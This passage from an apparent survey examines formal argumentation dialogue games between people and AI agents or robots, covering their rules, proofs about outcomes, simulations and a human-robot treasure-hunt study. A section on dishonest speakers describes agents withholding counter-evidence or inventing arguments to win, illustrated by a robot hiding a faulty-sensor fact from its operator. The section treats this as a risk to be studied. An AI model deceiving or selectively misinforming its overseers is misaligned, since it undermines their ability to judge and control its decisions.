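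If the patient accepts at move 2, the dialogue ends before the second coach can object. Snaith and colleagues defend this by arguing that a coach with less expertise should not question a goal that the patient has already accepted from the lead coach. But an obliging patient would then end up with the goal "no snacks", which another coach considers harsh, and they begin their own paper by warning against goals that patients simply accept as they are.

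They wrote the game in a language for specifying dialogue games and planned to use it in prototypes for Council of Coaches, a European project that later tried out its virtual coaches with users. The paper includes no test with patients.

### Asking what a goal is for

None of the coaches can ask the patient a question. In 2003, Rahwan and colleagues defined three locutions for asking about a goal, one for each kind of support that a goal can have. A party uses REQ-JUST to ask which beliefs justify a goal, REQ-ACHIEVE to ask how the other party expects to achieve it, and REQ-PURPOSE to ask which supergoal it serves. The other party must answer with an assertion about the link between the goal and that support. The remaining seven locutions are for proposing, accepting and rejecting goals, for asserting, challenging and accepting beliefs, and for passing.

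The sale of the car takes twelve moves in this notation. The buyer proposes the wagon and the seller accepts, but she rejects his next proposal, a price of $10,000. He passes the turn back to her, and she asks the wagon's purpose with REQ-PURPOSE(wagon). He answers that the wagon is instrumental to having a big car, instr(wagon, bigCar), and she asserts the same of a modern sedan. He proposes the sedan and then $10,000 again, and she accepts both. Without the pass, strict turn-taking would have forced the buyer to say something else before the seller could ask her question.

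A coach using the same locution could have asked the patient what the snacks were for. If the patient had answered that fetching a snack was their only break in a long shift at a desk, a short walk might have been a better goal than an apple.

Rahwan and colleagues only sketch these rules, without commitment stores. They leave a full protocol for future work, including the question of whether such dialogues always end. In their example, the seller accepts the wagon at the second move and the sedan at the tenth. No rule cancels the first acceptance, so by the test Snaith and colleagues use, the parties would have agreed on both cars.

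They also require an agent to believe whatever it asserts. McBurney and colleagues left this condition out of their own protocol because nobody can verify it. The dialogue would contain the same moves even if the seller knew that her sedans were cramped.

### Stating and denying a proposal

In *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney turn their scheme for proposing an action into a game called PARMA, which has 24 locutions. A speaker states the scheme's five parts in order, from the circumstances to the value. Each statement requires the commitments that came before it and adds to the speaker's commitment store. The other party can ask about any part, and the speaker must then state it or admit to not knowing. The other party can also deny a part, but only once the speaker is committed to it.

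Suppose the search robot has stated that someone is knocking in the stairwell, that it should climb the stairs, and that it would then be on the top floor. The operator knows that the battery is low and denies that climbing the stairs would get the robot to the top floor. If the robot accepts the denial, it becomes committed to the opposite of what it said about the climb. If it rejects the denial, the two have reached a disagreement.

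In the Java program that Atkinson and colleagues wrote for two human participants, the dialogue stops at that point. The program checks every move, reports illegal moves, and displays the participants' commitments, so that they can see where they agree, exactly where they disagree, and what they might attack. Atkinson and colleagues leave the dialogues that would resolve the disagreement for later work.

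In the coaching game, an objection can lead directly to a revised goal. PARMA has no locution for revising, so a party who gives way on one part has to state a new proposal. This fits PARMA's purpose, because Atkinson and colleagues wrote it for persuasion, where at least one party supports an action from the start and wants the other to endorse it.

### Deciding together

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, begin with an open question instead, such as where to go for dinner, on which nobody has taken a position. Their dialogue has eight stages:

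- Open: someone raises the question.
- Inform: the participants discuss goals, constraints, relevant facts, and the perspectives from which they will judge proposals, such as cost or risk.
- Propose: they suggest actions.
- Consider: they comment on the suggestions from those perspectives.
- Revise: they change the actions, or the goals, constraints or even the question, in response to the comments.
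- Recommend: one participant puts an action forward for decision.
- Confirm: everyone accepts it a second time.
- Close: they leave.

Participants can return to most stages as often as they like. This design follows the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who held that a good response to an objection is often to change the proposal. His example is a law permitting euthanasia, which greedy relatives might abuse. Its supporters can respond by requiring that the patient be of sound mind and consent beforehand. The robot responded in the same way when it offered to look from the landing.

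The locutions distinguish proposing from asserting. An assertion goes into the speaker's commitment store, and anyone can then ask the speaker to justify it. The speaker must either do so in an embedded persuasion dialogue or retract the assertion. A proposal creates no commitment, so a participant can suggest something without being ready to defend it. Hitchcock and colleagues think this is important because the best option may be one for which no single participant has a good argument at first. The storeroom in the damaged building was such an option, because the robot knew about the knocking, the operator knew about the stairs, and neither fact alone was a good argument for the storeroom. If agents were allowed to propose only what they could already justify, the storeroom would not have been discussed.

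In their example, three participants discuss the health risks of mobile phones. One suggests banning sales, and another suggests doing nothing. The participants note that a ban carries the lowest risk but a high economic cost, so the first suggests limiting use. Another objects that this is impractical, and the first then states a preference for the ban over limits. The game's rules allow this statement only because the participants have already evaluated both options from some perspective. The example ends there, without a decision.

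A decision needs every participant's assent. When one participant recommends an action, all the others must assert it, and then everyone must assert it again to confirm. Participants can raise and change goals along the way, but the final decision is always about an action. The 2001 version has no locution for rejecting a recommendation and doesn't need one, since a participant can block a recommendation by saying nothing. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007) sets out the rules in full. A 2008 blog outline of that article, with the same title, lists "reject" as a locution.

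Hitchcock and colleagues contrast their framework with TRAINS, a computer assistant for a human rail-freight scheduler, whose designers assumed that the human's goal came first. In their framework the participants are equals. That may suit a group of software agents, but it would give the robot a veto over the operator. Hitchcock and colleagues mention majority voting as a possible extension, but with only two participants, a majority still requires both to agree. A person and an agent therefore need some other rule for deadlock. The obvious one is to let the person decide, but that would bring back the inequality of TRAINS.

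Circumstances can also change while the parties are still talking. In the damaged building, for example, the knocking might stop between the recommendation and the confirmation. *Missing phases of deliberation dialogue for real applications* extends the model to handle such changes and proposes criteria for when to stop deliberating.

### Arguing about a refusal

A person who dislikes a proposed goal will probably begin by refusing it. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, Van Veenen and Prakken let the parties argue about such a refusal. They add a locution called why-reject to a simple bargaining game in which the parties request, offer, accept, reject and withdraw. A party who receives a why-reject must either withdraw from the negotiation or claim that the offer is unacceptable. The claim opens a persuasion dialogue inside the negotiation, in which the parties can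 ask why, argue, concede and retract. They cannot go back to making offers while either of them has a legal move left in the argument.

In the worked example, Olga offers Paul a Peugeot for 10,000 and he rejects it. She asks why. He says he doesn't want a French car because French cars are unsafe, and cites a car magazine as his expert source. She replies that the magazine is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. This is an undercutting attack, because it challenges the inference that the claim is true because the magazine makes it. Paul concedes both of her premises but answers that the magazine has a very high reputation and that such magazines are usually unbiased. Olga asks how he knows about its reputation. He has no good answer, so he retracts his objection to French cars and then his claim that the offer was unacceptable.

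The result of the argument limits the bargaining that follows, because an offer is legal only if it is consistent with both parties' commitments. If Olga had conceded Paul's objection, she could not have offered him another French car. Since he has retracted it, she can now offer one, perhaps a cheaper Peugeot. Paul can still make a counteroffer or withdraw.

Every reply must be relevant, meaning it could change who is winning. A move stands if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it has failed, and it falls if some attack on it stands. The turn passes as soon as a reply changes the status of the opening move. These rules keep the parties on topic while letting them return to earlier moves. For example, after losing the argument about the magazine, Paul could have looked for other evidence that French cars are unsafe.

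Van Veenen and Prakken show that adding argument to the simple bargaining game never raises the maximum number of negotiation moves needed to reach a given deal, and sometimes lowers it, because the argument rules out some offers. This count excludes the moves in the argument itself, and Paul and Olga make fourteen of those when arguing about a Peugeot. The argument may never end, because one party can always ask the other to defend another premise. Van Veenen and Prakken consider this an advantage, since people may consult others or learn something new in the meantime.

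For a person facing a persistent agent, it looks more like a flaw. Rahwan and colleagues would let Paul refuse French cars as a matter of taste, but here Olga can ask him to defend his taste like any other premise. Read strictly, the rules also prevent him from leaving in the middle of the argument. Withdrawing is a negotiation move, so it is legal only when he has no persuasion moves left. Because retracting is a persuasion move, he would have to give up his objection before he could leave. Software can easily keep asking "why?" indefinitely, while a customer will sooner or later retract just to end the argument.

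### Questioning a plan

In the planning dialogue by Mahesar and Parsons, the user cannot refuse, so there is no such argument over a refusal. The planner presents a plan, and the user can ask four set questions, one about the whole plan and one each about an action, a state and a goal. The planner answers each with an argument, and the user may not ask the same question about the same part of the plan twice.

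If the planner cannot construct an answer, the plan is invalid. If the user asks every possible question and gets an answer each time, the plan is valid. The user may also stop earlier, and the explanation then counts as acceptable. This would be so even if the user still had doubts and had only run out of time. The user cannot propose another goal or revise the plan, so the dialogue can expose a faulty plan but cannot produce a better one.

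### A system that chooses what to argue

A dialogue game determines which moves are legal but not which legal move an agent should make. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge this, but only outline the mechanisms an agent would need, such as those for recognising a need for deliberation or revising a proposal. Researchers working on natural-language systems had already studied how to choose a move. In 1995 Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, described how a system that advises a user on a plan could decide when to disagree, what to attack and which evidence to give.

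They model the dialogue as a cycle. One party makes a proposal and the other evaluates it. If the proposal is not acceptable, the evaluator suggests a modification, which the first party evaluates in turn. Their transcripts of real consultations had shown that people do not always settle a disagreement in a single exchange.

In their example, the system believes that Dr. Smith will teach a course on AI next semester. The user replies that Dr. Smith won't, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system evaluates the reason before the conclusion. It accepts that someone on sabbatical does not teach, but it has evidence against the sabbatical itself. Dr. Smith has postponed it until 1997, and next year he will not be visiting IBM, which is perhaps the only place he would want to spend it. The system therefore does not accept that he is going on sabbatical next year or that he won't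 teach the course.

The system then predicts whether refuting the user's reason would be enough to change the user's mind about the conclusion. If so, it attacks the reason (undermining). If not, it considers attacking the conclusion (rebuttal) or both. Here it predicts that refuting the claim about the sabbatical will be enough.

It also predicts that a bare denial would not convince this user, who stated the sabbatical as a fact, but that either piece of evidence would. To choose between them, the system favours evidence in which it has the most confidence, then evidence that is new to the user, and then the shortest chain of reasons. Here it chooses by confidence and replies that Dr. Smith is not going on sabbatical next year because he has postponed it until 1997. The user can accept this or dispute it, which starts another round of the cycle.

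The design restrains the system in several ways. The system does not dispute a bad reason if it accepts the conclusion anyway. When the evidence on the two sides is close, it shares information with the user before taking a position, and it may then adopt the user's belief. It cannot modify the user's proposal until the user also believes the proposal was wrong.

The most important restraint is Chu-Carroll and Carberry's assumption that collaborative agents are, by definition, open and honest. Such agents don't present false or misleading information, and they don't hold information back for strategic reasons. The method for choosing evidence does not depend on this assumption, so a dishonest seller could use it too. It predicts what will change a particular user's mind, and its preference for new evidence comes from psychological research on what persuades people. In a dialogue game, anyone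 can check from the record whether a move was legal, but the user of this system would have no way to check whether it was being honest.

The 1995 model also covers only disputes about beliefs. The user sets the goal, and the system helps plan how to reach it. The system could argue that a student has picked the wrong semester for the AI course, but not that the student should be studying something else.

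### Who may do what

Rahwan and colleagues, Atkinson and colleagues, Hitchcock and colleagues, and van Veenen and Prakken all intended their rules for software agents, and the rules give both parties much the same moves. The two formal games written for dialogue between a person and a system, by Snaith and colleagues and by Mahesar and Parsons, give the person no way to reject a goal.

| Design | Propose | Question | Reject | Revise |
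|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snaith and colleagues | Lead coach | Coaches can challenge a goal; the patient can only be unsure | Nobody outright | Coaches; the patient, after a justification |
| Rahwan and colleagues | Either party | Either party, about justification, means or purpose | Either party | Either party, by a counter-proposal |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Either party | Either party, about each part of a proposal | Either party, by denying a part | No separate move; a party states a new proposal |
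| Hitchcock and colleagues | Any participant | Any participant, about what others have asserted | No separate move; silence blocks a decision | Any participant, by a new proposal |
| Van Veenen and Prakken | Either party | Either party, including about a refusal | Either party, but must give a reason or withdraw if asked | Either party, by a counteroffer |
| Mahesar and Parsons | Planner | User, with four set questions | Nobody | Nobody |
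| Chu-Carroll and Carberry | Either party | System, by sharing information when the evidence is close | Either party, with a proposed modification | Either party; a change needs both to agree |

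## Theory: what proofs and simulations show about the outcome

Following the rules of a dialogue game does not guarantee that the parties will finish, agree, or agree on something sensible. Researchers have proved theorems about all three, and run simulations where the mathematics became too hard. The results depend on each model's assumptions about the parties, and many of these are easier to accept for software than for people.

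### Whether the dialogue ends

A proof that a dialogue must end usually requires a finite set of moves and a ban on repeating them. Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis (2007), in *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation*, use both for a protocol in which two agents take turns making offers, giving arguments, or doing both at once. The agents have finitely many offers and arguments, so they eventually run out of new moves.

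A person has no such fixed stock. An operator can radio the rescue crew halfway through the discussion and come back with a new objection. Van Veenen and Prakken let the argument about the Peugeot go on without limit for much the same reason. To guarantee that a conversation with a person ends, a designer needs a time limit or a rule that lets the person stop.

### When the parties agree

In the model of Amgoud and colleagues, the agents choose from a fixed list of offers that both know. Each agent has arguments for some offers and arguments about the facts, and ranks them by strength. An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the attacked argument at least as high as the attacker. Arguments about facts can attack arguments for offers, but not the other way round, so an agent can't dismiss a fact because it dislikes the consequences. Each agent then uses Dung's extensions to sort the offers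 into four classes, ranked from best to worst.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | At least one argument for the offer belongs to every extension |
| Negotiable | Every argument for the offer belongs to some extensions but not to others |
| Unsupported | The agent has no argument for the offer |
| Rejected | No argument for the offer belongs to any extension |

An agent concedes when it proposes or accepts an offer even though it has others in a better class. It starts with its best offers and moves down only when it has run out of arguments for them and cannot counter what the other agent has said. It never proposes an offer it rejects. The dialogue succeeds as soon as both agents have made the same offer.

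One of their abstract examples fits the damaged building. The robot and the operator can choose the stairwell or the east wing, and both rank the argument for the stairwell above the argument for the east wing. But the operator also knows that the stairs are too weak, which defeats the argument for the stairwell. The robot therefore accepts the stairwell and rejects the east wing, and the operator does the opposite. If they exchanged only offers, they would not reach an agreement. When the operator tells the robot that the stairs are too weak, the robot adds this to its own arguments and no longer accepts the stairwell. The east wing then becomes acceptable to both.

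Arguing doesn't always help. In another of their examples, both agents already know all the arguments but rank them in opposite orders, so neither hears anything new and the negotiation fails.

Amgoud and colleagues state two main results about agreement. If some offer is acceptable to both agents at any step, the dialogue ends with such an offer. If the dialogue fails, there was no step at which both agents could have tolerated the same offer. One of their lesser theorems cannot be right as printed. It implies that an agent finds no offer acceptable if all its arguments support offers and its ranking contains no ties or cycles, but in one of their own examples such an agent does find an offer acceptable. The two main results don't obviously depend on that theorem, but the error is a reason to want to see the proofs, which they left to a technical report.

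The fixed list of offers is a more serious limit. Because nobody can add an offer, the operator and the robot could not have agreed on the storeroom in this model, nor the patient and the coaches on apples. Amgoud and colleagues planned to relax this assumption later. They also assume that each agent can rank any argument it might hear against its own, and that the ranking never changes. An operator, for example, would have to know in advance how much weight to give a report of knocking.

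### Whether arguing improves the agreement

Two parties can agree on something they would both regret if they knew more. In *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, Amgoud and Vesic (2011) therefore compare what the parties agree on with an ideal solution, an offer that both would accept if each knew all the other's arguments. They conclude that arguing can improve the quality of an outcome but never reduce it.

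One of their examples, adapted here to health coaching, shows how a compromise can go wrong. A patient prefers running, then walking, then swimming, while the coach prefers swimming, then running, then walking. Running looks like the natural compromise. They then tell each other everything they know, including something about the patient's knees. The patient now prefers swimming, then walking, then running, and the coach prefers walking, then swimming, then running. They still disagree about the best choice, but both now rank running last.

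The claim that arguing never makes things worse depends partly on what Amgoud and Vesic count as a loss. If arguing prevents a deal that the parties would have reached by exchanging offers, they count no loss, because at least one party would have agreed under a misapprehension. Their example is a buyer who prefers a house for its second bathroom until she learns how much energy it uses. That is sensible for a house, since the buyer can keep looking. In the damaged building, a failure to agree could mean that nobody searches anywhere.

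The result also depends on what the parties disclose. Amgoud and Vesic prove that if an ideal solution exists, some dialogue leads to it, such as one where the parties exchange every argument they don't already share. They say their results hold for any protocol and any strategy, but a selective speaker can make the outcome worse. Suppose the robot and the operator both favour the storeroom, and would still favour it if they knew everything. The robot mentions that the storeroom door has jammed but not that there is a second door. The operator then gives up on the storeroom, so the two no longer agree on an ideal solution.

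### How readily each side asserts and accepts

Agents with the same knowledge can also reach different results because they follow different rules for asserting and accepting claims. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) gave each agent one fixed attitude to asserting claims and another to accepting them. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses two of these attitudes in an example. A confident agent asserts anything for which it can construct an argument. A cautious agent accepts a claim only if it cannot construct a counterargument.

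Their example, written in logical symbols, can be retold with the robot and the operator. The robot hears knocking from a stairwell at the north end and wants to search it, because whoever is knocking needs rescue. It also believes that the building plans are accurate, and therefore that the stairs are concrete and so strong enough. The operator believes that the stairs are too weak and that the robot should therefore stay away. The operator also knows that the plans show the stairwell at the south end.

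In a persuasion dialogue, the robot asserts that it should search the stairwell, and the operator asserts the opposite. The robot asks why, and the operator says the stairs are too weak. The robot denies this, the operator repeats the claim, and the robot fails to persuade the operator.

In an information-seeking dialogue, the operator asks about the stairwell and the robot gives three reasons: there is knocking at the north end, whoever is knocking needs rescue, and if both are true, the robot should search there. The operator considers the reasons one at a time and accepts each because they have no counterargument to it. Together, the reasons imply that the robot should search the stairwell, although the operator still has a good argument against doing so.

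Both parties knew the same things in the second dialogue as in the first. The operator did worse because the rules required each premise to be tested separately and allowed no objection to the conclusion. An agent that can choose the type of dialogue may therefore get a result it could not have argued for directly.

### A dialogue that always succeeds

Vasileiou and colleagues designed a game for a different purpose, which they call dialectical reconciliation. An agent has made a decision, and a person wants to understand it. The game has four locutions.

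| Locution | Who may use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Person | To open the dialogue, or to ask for the grounds of a premise the agent has used |
| Support | Agent | To answer a query with an argument it has not used before |
| Refute | Either party | When that party has a new counterargument to something the other has said |
| Understand | Either party | When that party has no other move left |

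The last locution is "understand" rather than "agree" because the agent is not trying to convince the person. Each party only has to acknowledge what the other has said. The operator can understand why the robot wants to climb the stairs and still forbid it.

With the same beliefs as before, the dialogue goes further than the other two. The operator asks why the robot wants to search the stairwell, and the robot mentions the knocking. The operator objects that the stairs are too weak. The robot replies that they are concrete, and when the operator asks how it knows, it cites the plans. The operator then points out that the plans show the stairwell at the south end, but the robot has just said it is at the north end, so the plans can't be accurate. The robot has no answer and says "understand". The operator has nothing to add and says the same, which ends the dialogue.

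Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends, because both parties have finite knowledge, cannot repeat themselves, and can say "understand" when they have no other move. They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, even when, as here, the agent could not answer the last objection.

The second proof depends on how the person's knowledge changes afterwards. Let K be the person's knowledge base and P the premises of the agent's arguments. The updated knowledge base is

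K′ = (K ∪ P) \ M,

where M is a minimal set of items whose removal makes the result consistent. M may contain only items from K that are not also in P. In other words, the update adds the agent's premises, and if they conflict with anything the person had before, the person's items go. The agent's own knowledge is consistent and supports its decision. Once the update has added enough of the agent's premises, K′ must support the decision too. In the worst case, the update adds everything the agent said.

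In the example, the operator's knowledge base gains the robot's premises about the knocking, the concrete stairs and the plans. It loses the belief that the stairs are too weak, which the robot had disputed. It also loses the inference that plans with the stairwell in the wrong place can't be accurate, even though the robot never answered it.

This makes sense because Vasileiou and colleagues define K as the person's picture of what the agent knows. The robot believes that the plans are accurate, so an operator who wants an accurate picture of its reasoning should include that belief, however foolish it seems. Success means that the operator can see how the decision follows from what the robot believes.

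If K stood for the operator's own beliefs, the same formula would mean that every finished dialogue converts the operator to the agent's view, and that the update deletes any objection the agent failed to answer. The proof doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be true, so this would happen even if the agent were badly mistaken. A designer who used the theorem to guarantee agreement would be assuming that the operator always gives in.

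The model does not represent the person's own beliefs separately. Strictly speaking, when the operator objects that the stairs are too weak, the objection is based on a representation of the robot's beliefs. The robot's knowledge base doesn't change either. When the operator exposes the problem with the plans, the robot acknowledges it but keeps its decision. So the person can question the agent at length but cannot contest the decision, much as in Mahesar and Parsons's planning dialogue.

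Vasileiou and colleagues tested the game with people and in simulations with randomly generated knowledge bases of 200 to 800,000 formulas. They compared the dialogue with a single explanation by measuring how similar the person's knowledge base became to the agent's. The dialogue increased similarity more in 62 of 64 settings. With the largest knowledge bases and the most conflict, the increase was 67.6%, compared with 37.8% for the single explanation. But a longer dialogue copies more of the agent's premises into the person's knowledge base, so one would expect similarity to increase. The dialogues in that setting also averaged 556 moves, which is far too many for an operator.

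### When reasons do better than plain offers

Giving a reason takes time and attention, even between programs. Walker (1994), in *Discourse and Deliberation*, measured these costs in Design World, a simulation in which two agents agree how to furnish a two-room house. Each piece of furniture is worth some points, and both agents start with all the scores in memory. An agent's strategy is either to propose a piece without comment or to give its score first as a reason, for example that the green rug is worth 56 points. The reason only reminds the other agent of a score it already has, but people give such reminders too. Walker quotes someone choosing an Indian restaurant who tells the others to listen to Ramesh because he is Indian, which they all knew.

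Walker varied how much of its memory an agent could search, on a scale from 1 to 16, and scored each pair of agents as follows:

performance = points for the finished plan − cost of messages − cost of inferences − cost of searching memory.

She ran 100 dialogues for each strategy at each setting. When searching memory carried no penalty, giving reasons made performance worse for agents with a memory setting of 3, 4 or 5. The reminders pushed other pieces of furniture out of working memory, and in this task remembering the pieces was more useful than remembering their scores. When each step of a memory search carried a penalty of 0.01 and each message a penalty of 1, dialogues with reasons were more efficient. With those penalties, a message giving a reason is worthwhile if it saves more than 100 steps of searching.

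In Design World the agents want the same thing. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) simulates agents with separate goals, where each agent may need resources the other owns. The agents misjudge the value of those resources by up to 70% in either direction. In one version they can only bargain over the price, and if that fails they move on to their next-cheapest plan. In the other, after bargaining fails, an agent can also ask what the other wants the resources for and suggest a plan it believes is cheaper. Pasquier and colleagues call this reframing.

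They tested 29 levels of error for each agent and generated 100 problems for each combination of levels. They ran every problem with and without reframing, which makes 29 × 29 × 100 × 2 = 168,200 negotiations per scenario. The table shows how many more goals the agents achieved per 100 problems when they could reframe.

| Scenario | Errors | Whose goals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer and a seller | All | Buyer's | +2.2 |
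| Both have goals and both can reframe | All | Both agents' together | +8.1 |
| Both have goals and both can reframe | Both overestimate | Both agents' together | 0 |
| Both have goals, but only one can reframe | All | Those of the agent receiving suggestions | +4.2 |
| Both have goals, but only one can reframe | All | Those of the agent making suggestions | +0.2 |
| Both have goals, but only one can reframe | Receiver underestimates, suggester overestimates | Those of the agent making suggestions | −1.8 |

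The average gains are small partly because agents use reframing only after bargaining fails. When both agents overestimate what the other's resources are worth, they offer too much, reach a deal immediately, and never ask about goals. Reframing helps when an agent underestimates the other's resources and so offers too little, because it can correct a mistake that more bargaining would not.

Exchanging reasons sometimes led to failure where plain offers succeeded. Suppose each agent has three plans, and only the combination of both agents' third plans leads to a deal. Agents that can only bargain try their plans in order and reach the deal on the third attempt. If reframing is available, the second agent may tell the first, after one failure, that the first agent's third plan has the lowest cost. The first agent tries that plan immediately, while the second is still on its second plan. By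 the time the second agent reaches its third plan, the first has moved on, and they never find the deal. The advice about cost was correct, but it did harm because it came at the wrong time. Pasquier and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

Reframing also takes more messages. In the detailed example, agents that can only bargain send each other 14 messages after stating their needs, and one of them achieves its goal. With reframing, they send 28, of which 11 are about goals and plans, and both achieve their goals. Software can easily handle 14 extra messages, but a patient might find that a lot of conversation about one evening's exercise.

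### If a speaker is not honest

An agent in this simulation believes whatever the other tells it about costs. If told that another plan costs less, it adjusts its estimates until they agree. Pasquier and colleagues list several ways to exploit this, including hiding a goal, inventing one and giving false information. They could not prove that agents do best by following the rules honestly, but they also found no clear incentive to cheat. They argue that an agent would struggle to work out a profitable deception for the same reason they could not complete the proof, which is that the problem is too complex, though this argument becomes weaker as agents get better at reasoning.

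Even an honest agent in the simulation favors its own interests. If it knows several plans it believes would be cheaper for the other party, it first suggests the one that would earn itself the most.

In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) build a single argumentation framework from everything two agents say. They prove that if a dialogue meets their test for success, its claim is acceptable in that framework. They also state that agents may make up rules they don't hold, so the proof can be correct even if one party lies throughout. The theorem guarantees that the conclusion follows from what the agents said, but not that what they said is true or complete.

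In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) asked when agents would choose to disclose all their arguments. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to write rules that give self-interested parties reason to be honest. In their model, agents submit arguments and the mechanism computes the grounded extension from them. An agent can hide arguments but cannot invent them, and it wants as many of its own as possible to be accepted. Rahwan and Larson proved that full disclosure is an agent's best strategy if none of its arguments attacks another of its own, directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks.

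Otherwise, an agent can get its way by withholding information, without inventing any, as the dispute over the heating pipe shows. The robot's claim that the heating is off (A) defeats the operator's claim about the pipe (B), so the case for the stairwell (C) stands. Suppose the robot also knows that its information about the heating comes from a faulty sensor (D), so D attacks A. If the robot discloses everything, the grounded extension is {D, B}, and the case for the stairwell fails. If it withholds D, the grounded extension is {A, C}, and the case for the stairwell stands.

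Rahwan and Larson's condition fails here because the robot knows something that counts against its own case. This is normal for a well-informed agent, since anyone who has looked at both sides of a question will have arguments that conflict. The agents most useful to a person are therefore also the most likely to gain by leaving something out.

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) also lets players use false arguments to win. Whether an opponent can refute such an argument depends on what the opponent knows. A second robot with its own sensors might detect the first robot's false argument, but an operator outside the building who sees only what the first robot sends probably could not.

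### The person in the models

To prove anything about a dialogue with a person, a researcher has to represent the person by something that changes by rule: a list of formulas, a ranking of arguments, or an estimate of prices. The proof then shows what happens if the person changes in that way, but not what an operator will do after running out of counterarguments. The operator might accept the stairwell, ask for more time, or refuse on a hunch that turns out to be right.

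Simulations have the same limit. Walker's agents have the most lifelike memory, based on a model that had reproduced many findings about human memory, but they don't lose patience, take offence or wonder why the other party wants a particular rug. More runs wouldn't help either. Pasquier and colleagues varied the problems and the errors across 168,200 negotiations per scenario, but any agent that received a suggestion revised its estimates by the same formula. It would take an experiment with patients to find out whether they would revise anything after hearing the same suggestion from a health coach.

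## Experiments with people: agents that argue about a shared plan

Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, had 60 people play a treasure hunt with two robots, in a game designed to resemble urban search and rescue. One robot argued with the person about where to search, and the other obeyed. Azhar and Sklar describe their system as the first to use formal argumentation between people and physical robots. Teams with the arguing robot took longer to plan, but they finished the search faster and scored higher. The experiment is good evidence that the arguing robot was the better teammate in this game, but much weaker evidence that arguing was the reason.

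### Agreeing on a goal before a plan

*A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Sklar, Azhar and colleagues, describes an early design for the system, ArgHRI ("HRI" stands for "human-robot interaction"). The person and the robot list possible goals and agree on one, then do the same with plans for achieving it. Before each action, they check that the goal and the plan are still valid. If the goal has failed, they drop both and start again. If only the plan has failed, they keep the goal and look for another plan. The robot also checks its surroundings after every dialogue, since conditions may change during a long one.

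The design has five types of dialogue. Persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking deal with beliefs, while negotiation and deliberation deal with plans and goals. In a negotiation, one party asks the other to take on a task, and the other can accept, refuse, ask why, or offer to do it in return for something else. In a deliberation, one party proposes an action, and the other accepts it or names an action it would prefer.

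The version that people used in the treasure hunt had only the three types of dialogue about beliefs, so it treated a dispute over a plan as a dispute over the belief that the robot should search certain rooms in a certain order. In a persuasion dialogue, the other party can accept that belief, deny it or ask for the reasons behind it, but cannot suggest an alternative plan, as it could in a deliberation dialogue.

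### How the robot chooses a dialogue

The robot stores its own beliefs separately from the beliefs it ascribes to the person. It learns the person's beliefs only from what the person has said in their dialogues, and does not try to model all of them. For any statement b, it chooses a type of dialogue by comparing the two sets of beliefs.

| | The person believes b | The person believes b is false | The person has no view |
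|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes b | No dialogue | Persuasion | Information-seeking |
| The robot believes b is false | Persuasion | No dialogue | Information-seeking |
| The robot has no view | Information-seeking | Information-seeking | Inquiry |

Suppose a person and a robot are considering whether a photograph shows a treasure. If the robot can't tell but thinks the person can, it asks. If neither can tell, they try to work it out together in an inquiry. If they disagree, one of them tries to persuade the other.

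The robot may assert only what it has stored as a fact or can derive from its facts and rules. A separate program, ArgTrust, searches for evidence for and against each conclusion. It then accepts the conclusion, rejects it or leaves it undecided, and returns the evidence in each case. Azhar and Sklar use "undermining" for an attack on a conclusion and "rebuttal" for an attack on its support, which reverses the usual meanings.

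Whatever the person says goes into their commitment store, and the robot can reason with it immediately, but the robot revises its own beliefs only when the dialogue ends. Sklar and Azhar (2015), in *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems*, also describe how to run several dialogues at once while keeping the participants' beliefs consistent.

Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, would call this a two-way system, because the user can change the knowledge it reasons with. In a one-way system, the user can only question the reasoning. Users can challenge a two-way system more fully, but they can also mislead it. Azhar and Sklar assume that the person tells the truth, and acknowledge that this limits the system's use in the real world. The assumption is reasonable in a game where the person and the robot share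 a score.

### The treasure hunt

The robot searches an arena that the person cannot see directly. The person has a map showing the robot's position, the last five images from the room it visited most recently, the score, and the robot's remaining energy. Moving, using sensors and sending data all consume energy, so the robot cannot search everywhere. The team gains points for identifying treasures correctly and loses points for mistakes.

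Once per game, before the robot set off, each team had to decide which rooms to search and in what order. It might then have to decide several times whether the robot's images showed any treasure.

The arguing robot was called Fiona and the obeying robot Mary. With Fiona, the person and the robot each planned a route, then compared the two. Fiona used A*, a standard algorithm for finding efficient paths. With Mary, the person alone planned the route from the map and decided what the images showed, though Mary worked out its own path from one room to the next.

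People talked to Fiona by choosing from a menu. In one game, a participant wanted the robot to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5, in that order, while Fiona preferred 4, 5, 6 and 3. Fiona announced a conflict and let the participant agree, disagree or ask why. The participant asked why, Fiona replied that her route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed.

If the participant had clicked "Disagree", Fiona would have followed the participant's route. Azhar and Sklar say the two players had to agree before the robot acted, but the person could settle this dispute with one click. They gave the person the final decision partly because people are legally responsible for what robots do. Letting one party decide avoids the deadlock that can arise when both have a veto.

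The menu had no option for giving a reason, changing part of Fiona's route or suggesting a third one, so the dispute could end only with one of the two routes the players had started with. The players could not reach a compromise such as the storeroom in the damaged building or the apples in the coaching game.

### What the teams achieved

Each participant played with both robots, half of them starting with Fiona and half with Mary. Twenty-seven people played with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones. Nearly all participants were undergraduates, and about half had never worked with a robot.

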